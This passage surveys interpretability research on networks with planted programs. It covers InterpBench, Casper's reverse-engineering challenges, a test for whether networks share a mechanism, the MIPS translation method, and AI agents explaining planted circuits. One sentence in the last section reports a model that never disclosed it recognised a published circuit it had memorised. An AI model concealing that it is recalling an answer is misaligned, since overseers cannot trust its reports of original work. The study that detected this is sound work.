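4. Assign these parts to layers, so that every quantity is ready when a later part needs it.
5. Give each quantity its own axes in the network's activity, and connect the parts.
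6. Write out the weights.

The fifth step makes a compiled network unusually easy to read. The network that counts x's has 14 axes, of which 12 hold the input and two hold the quantities in the table. Most of a compiled network's weights are zero. Networks produced by ordinary training are less tidy, so a method that works on compiled networks might fail on trained ones.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to represent the same quantities on fewer axes. The x-counting network still worked with six axes instead of 14. The compressed sorting network also gave almost perfect answers, but its activity no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each number's destination as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network had a separate axis for every possible destination. Even this limited training had changed how the sorting network worked,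 so researchers could no longer rely on the planted program to check explanations of it.

### More realistic weights

Gupta and colleagues found a way to train more realistic networks whose programs are still known. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which run RASP programs. They begin with a compiled network and a new one with random weights, and assign each part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. They then train the new network to pass the usual test of a candidate program, by making the same interchange intervention in both networks and adjusting the new network's weights until the outputs agree.

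This procedure has a loophole, because unassigned parts can also affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the researchers assign that quantity to one unit. Two unassigned units might add x and −x to the output. These contributions cancel out in ordinary runs, and swapping the assigned unit gives the predicted result, but swapping just one of the unassigned units changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the unassigned parts too, and penalise the network whenever this changes its output. They trained the 16 networks in their main experiments until both kinds of swap always gave the right result on new inputs.

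The trained weights look much like those of an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare automatic circuit searches. The popular search that tests components one at a time found the planted circuits clearly more accurately than a rival, though the two had seemed about equally good on circuits people had found by hand.

But some of this lead may come from how the researchers planted the programs. Training to perfect scores left the networks' outputs very insensitive to small changes, and the rival method relies on measuring that sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues say the planted circuits, which serve as the correct answers, may not be entirely true. Setting parts outside the planted circuit to their average values had no effect, but setting them to zero did. However, many researchers already consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test.

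Planted networks are also small, and each runs only one program, so Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". Training also doesn't always find the program that a person would write. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that when Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks they had solved in RASP, the attention patterns matched the programs to varying degrees, and only partially for reversing a string.

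### Casper's image challenge

In February 2023, Casper, who thought proposing a program was the hard step, published two networks and invited others to explain them. Casper had invented a rule for each network and used it to label the training data. Because this planted the programs in the data and not in the weights, Casper knew what each network had learned to imitate but not what steps it took. Solvers had to recover each rule and explain how its network worked.

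One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Solvers received the network and the pictures, but not the correct labels. Casper told them that the network was right on 95.58% of test pictures and that the labelling rule could be stated in one sentence, and gave them a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

To find the answer, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, plotted the activity of a layer of 200 units, and the pictures formed a V. Pictures near the corner had the label 0, and those along either arm had the label 1. They then used feature visualisation on every unit and found that some responded to a shape like a 1 and others to its negative, with light and dark reversed.

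The hint picture was at the very end of one arm. They looked at the picture at the end of the other arm, a zero, but it led nowhere. Then they tried the negative of the hint picture, which fitted the second arm perfectly. After some trial and error, they arrived at a rule that subtracts a half from each pixel of the hint picture, multiplies the result by the matching pixel of the picture being labelled, and adds up the products. The label is 0 if the total is in a middle range and 1 otherwise. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures.

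Casper's actual rule measured the difference in brightness between the two pictures at each pixel and added up the differences. Pictures with a small or large total got the label 1, and those in between got 0. The two rules look different, but if a pixel has brightness x in the picture and c in the hint, and c is either 0 or 1, then:

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½)

The total difference therefore falls exactly as the solvers' total rises, and the rules disagree only because some pixels in the hint picture are grey. The solvers had found the same function by a different calculation.

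The solvers also tested their account of the mechanism, in which 48 units detected the 1, 31 detected its negative, and the other 121 did nothing. Turning off the negative detectors reduced the network to guessing on pictures that resembled the negative, but barely affected its labels for pictures that resembled the 1. Turning off the 1 detectors had the opposite effect. The solvers then replaced every unit's activity with its activity on another picture that their account treated as equivalent, and 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

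In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability but regretted giving the hint. Another person had used it to find the rule by trying out pictures, without looking inside the network. The hint supplied much of the candidate program, although Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

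### The challenge solved with an asterisk

The other network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it was right on 97.27% of the rest. Solvers could see a picture of all the correct labels beside the network's own. The hidden rule started with a score of zero and changed it as follows:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
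2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down, add its remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5.
4. If y < 133 − x and the score is below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 16 and y = 40, the score goes to 3, then 1, then −4, and finally 1.5, so the label is 1. When x is 16, the label is 1 for y from 2 to 48 and 0 otherwise. When x is 17, the label is 0 for y up to 2 and 1 for larger y. Neighbouring values of x can therefore have quite different patterns of labels.

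Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's second post explains how the network works but doesn't recover the rule. Attention seemed to matter little, because the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs when they fixed attention at its average values. With attention fixed, each number adds a fixed amount to two totals, and the output is 1 if both totals are high enough. When they replaced activity in the full network with activity that should be equivalent under this account, 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

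The amounts each number adds to the totals form long, irregular lists. The solvers concluded that the network had memorised a compressed form of the shapes in the training data and filled in the missing pairs from nearby ones. They argued that nobody could read Casper's rule from the weights because the network had not learned it.

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". The solvers had explained the network but hadn't found the rule, as the challenge originally required. Casper could have refused them the prize, especially as one purpose of the challenge was to show how hard recovering the rule would be, but thought the work was thorough enough to win.

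### Interpolation or a program?

Casper concluded more broadly that researchers may wrongly think networks generally learn compact programs, because they often choose tasks with neat solutions. If many networks instead interpolate, filling in answers from nearby examples, researchers shouldn't expect to find many programs like the one for modular addition. Casper thought people might then learn little about the world even from a network they understood very well.

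The solvers didn't regard this as a failure. They had wanted to know what the network was doing, and they didn't expect Casper's rule to help them predict its behaviour better. Their reply is reasonable, because a search for a network's program should recover the program the network runs, even when a different program generated its training data.

A later post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, challenges the idea that this network has no coherent program. It notes that for any value of x, the correct label changes at most twice as y increases, so a program could store a pattern for each x, such as "0, then 1, then 0", along with the points where the label changes. The post argues that the network builds these patterns from a few simple operations, such as favouring 1 for every y, or favouring 0 for high values of y.

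Four of the network's 1,024 hidden units, each performing one of these operations, reproduced 98.7% of its labels. These four were chosen deliberately from about 45 billion possible sets, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. However, most of the other units with large effects fell into similar groups. Attention also mattered more than the original solvers had thought. With all eight attention heads fixed, the network gave the same answer as the original for 92.9% of pairs. Leaving two heads free raised this to 98.9%.

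This account may also help explain why the network's mistakes lay near curved boundaries, a question Casper had raised. The network made no mistakes for values of x whose label never changes, and tended to make the most for those whose label changes twice. The author suggests that attention passes on x accurately but y only roughly, so the network can select the right pattern but can't determine exactly where the label changes.

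The author built another transformer by hand to run a similar program, which shows that a transformer can run it but not that the trained network does. Casper found the case compelling and noted that the two analyses of the process differed a fair amount. They may be partly compatible, because the original solvers described the totals that the hidden units receive, while the later author described what individual units do with those totals.

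The author also questioned whether interpolation and a coherent program are mutually exclusive, since the network could use a program to choose a pattern for each x and interpolate to place the changes. This seems plausible, because about 56 training pairs for each x would often be enough to learn that x's pattern without discovering a formula. One network can't show how common either kind of solution is, and Casper had deliberately made the rule complicated. Researchers can find more such cases in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of small trained networks to reverse-engineer. One of them counts how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten.

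### Comparing networks without naming the program

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks run the same program even if that program is too hard to find. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two programs as equivalent if every network that runs one also counts as running the other.

To compare networks A and B, they first make a variant of A that should run the same program, for instance by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then ask whether A's activity is more similar to the variant's or to B's, where similarity means how well a linear map can convert each network's activity into the other's. They also do this the other way round, with a variant of B. If f is the share of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score is:

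1 − |2f − 1|

If A and B run the same program, B should be as close to A as A's own variant is, so f should be about 50% and the score about 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, f is 100% and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP programs for the task. Four sort the list and check that the result is in the right order. The other two count, which works because ten numbers from 1 to 10 must include all of them if none repeats. The researchers used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 networks for each program, with different designs and weights.

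Networks that shared a program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test therefore distinguished the individual programs and showed which ones work in similar ways.

Sun and Toneva then applied the test to language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, using the task of naming who received the drink from John. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this, while Pythia models of all sizes use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, and they don't know why.

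The results with planted programs are better evidence than those with language models. Language models in the same family share a design and training data as well as a program, so their activity might be similar because of the design or data. The earlier circuit analyses of these models could also be wrong.

The test could save researchers a lot of work. If a Pythia model with 160 million weights runs the same program as one with 2.8 billion, they can study the small model and apply the explanation to the large one. They might also test a candidate program by planting it in new networks and comparing them with a trained network.

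However, the test can't identify the program that networks share, so someone still has to propose one. The test also needs variants that keep the same program. For the language models, Sun and Toneva could make these only because other researchers had already identified the parts that matter. A low score doesn't always mean that the steps differ. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network stored each destination as one number instead of on separate axes. A linear map can turn the separate axes into the number but can't do the reverse, so networks that run the same program might score low just because they store destinations differently.

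### Translating small networks automatically

A computer can sometimes propose the program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, updating an internal state. MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups together states that are nearly identical. It then tries to label the groups with bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output.

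For a network that adds binary numbers, MIPS found four groups of states and labelled them with two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The formulas it found were those of the adder used in chips. Michaud and colleagues then used a program verifier to prove that the Python code correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones the network was not trained on.

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading language models, solved 30 of the tasks when given short lists of examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 52% success rate applies only to networks that already solved their task.

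Simplifying the weights made the programs much easier to read. For a network that added the last five numbers in a list, the simplified version stored those numbers and added them up. Without the simplification, MIPS gave a program that computed the same sums but was full of constants such as 198 and 483, and a reader would learn very little from it.

MIPS needs to be given the possible building blocks of a program, though not a list of complete programs. It failed on tasks such as finding the most common number so far, because the networks tracked continuous quantities and MIPS looks only for bits and whole numbers. On other tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of states. Michaud and colleagues say a person could still work out the formula from such a table, but MIPS's search could not.

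Larger networks would also be much harder. MIPS labels groups of states with bits by trying every possible assignment and keeping the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 21 trillion for four.

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) instead trains a network to translate weights into RASP programs. The compiler can produce any number of training examples, each pairing a program with its weights. A translator that learns only from compiled networks may have trouble with ordinary ones, whose weights look very different.

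### AI agents on planted circuits

Khan and colleagues tested AI agents on 84 circuits from InterpBench, which let them check every explanation against the original RASP program. They told each agent which parts belonged to the circuit and gave it some examples of inputs and outputs. For each part, the agent made observations, proposed a role, and designed an intervention to test it. If the test failed, it tried another hypothesis. Finally, it assigned each part one of five broad roles and described the task as a whole.

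| | GPT-5.4 | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts given the right broad role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Score for describing parts (out of 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The figures for broad roles look better than they are, because an agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time. Describing the parts is a harder test. Descriptions that got the main role right but included false claims about the mechanism earned half marks. Gemini's result for whole tasks is also limited evidence that it understood the circuits, since an agent might guess from the examples that a network counts x's.

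Besides writing faulty code, the stronger models sometimes left their test plans incomplete or ended an analysis before they had confirmed or rejected their idea.

Khan and colleagues also tried two of the models on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten parts, including some that turned out to be redundant. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These results suggest that agents can be useful on naturally trained networks, but another team had published an analysis of the circuit in 2025, so the models' training data may have included information about it.

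### New programs or familiar ones?

It is easy to miss when an agent remembers an answer. Haklay and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.1 analysed a well-known circuit for naming the right person in a sentence, it never mentioned recognising the circuit. They found signs of memorisation only because they tested for it.

Planted circuits make it much harder for an agent to recall a published answer, and Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two versions of that naming task to prevent such recall. But the remaining programs do familiar things such as counting, sorting and working out fractions. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs in InterpBench, so some of the hidden answers are programs a language model has already produced. An agent's success on these programs shows that it can match a known kind of program to an unfamiliar network, but not that it could find a program unlike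 any in its training data.

MIPS depends less on what people have already written, because the network learns the method during training and MIPS isn't trained on human code. Michaud and colleagues hope it could find new algorithms. Their main example, however, is the binary adder, which engineers already knew well.

A planted program can't fully test whether a method finds programs nobody has thought of, because someone had to think of the planted one first. Networks like the one in Casper's number challenge are a better test, since training produced that network's steps and they differed from the rule Casper had in mind. But such networks have no known correct answer to check a result against, and researchers still don't know which of the two explanations of Casper's network is closer to the truth.
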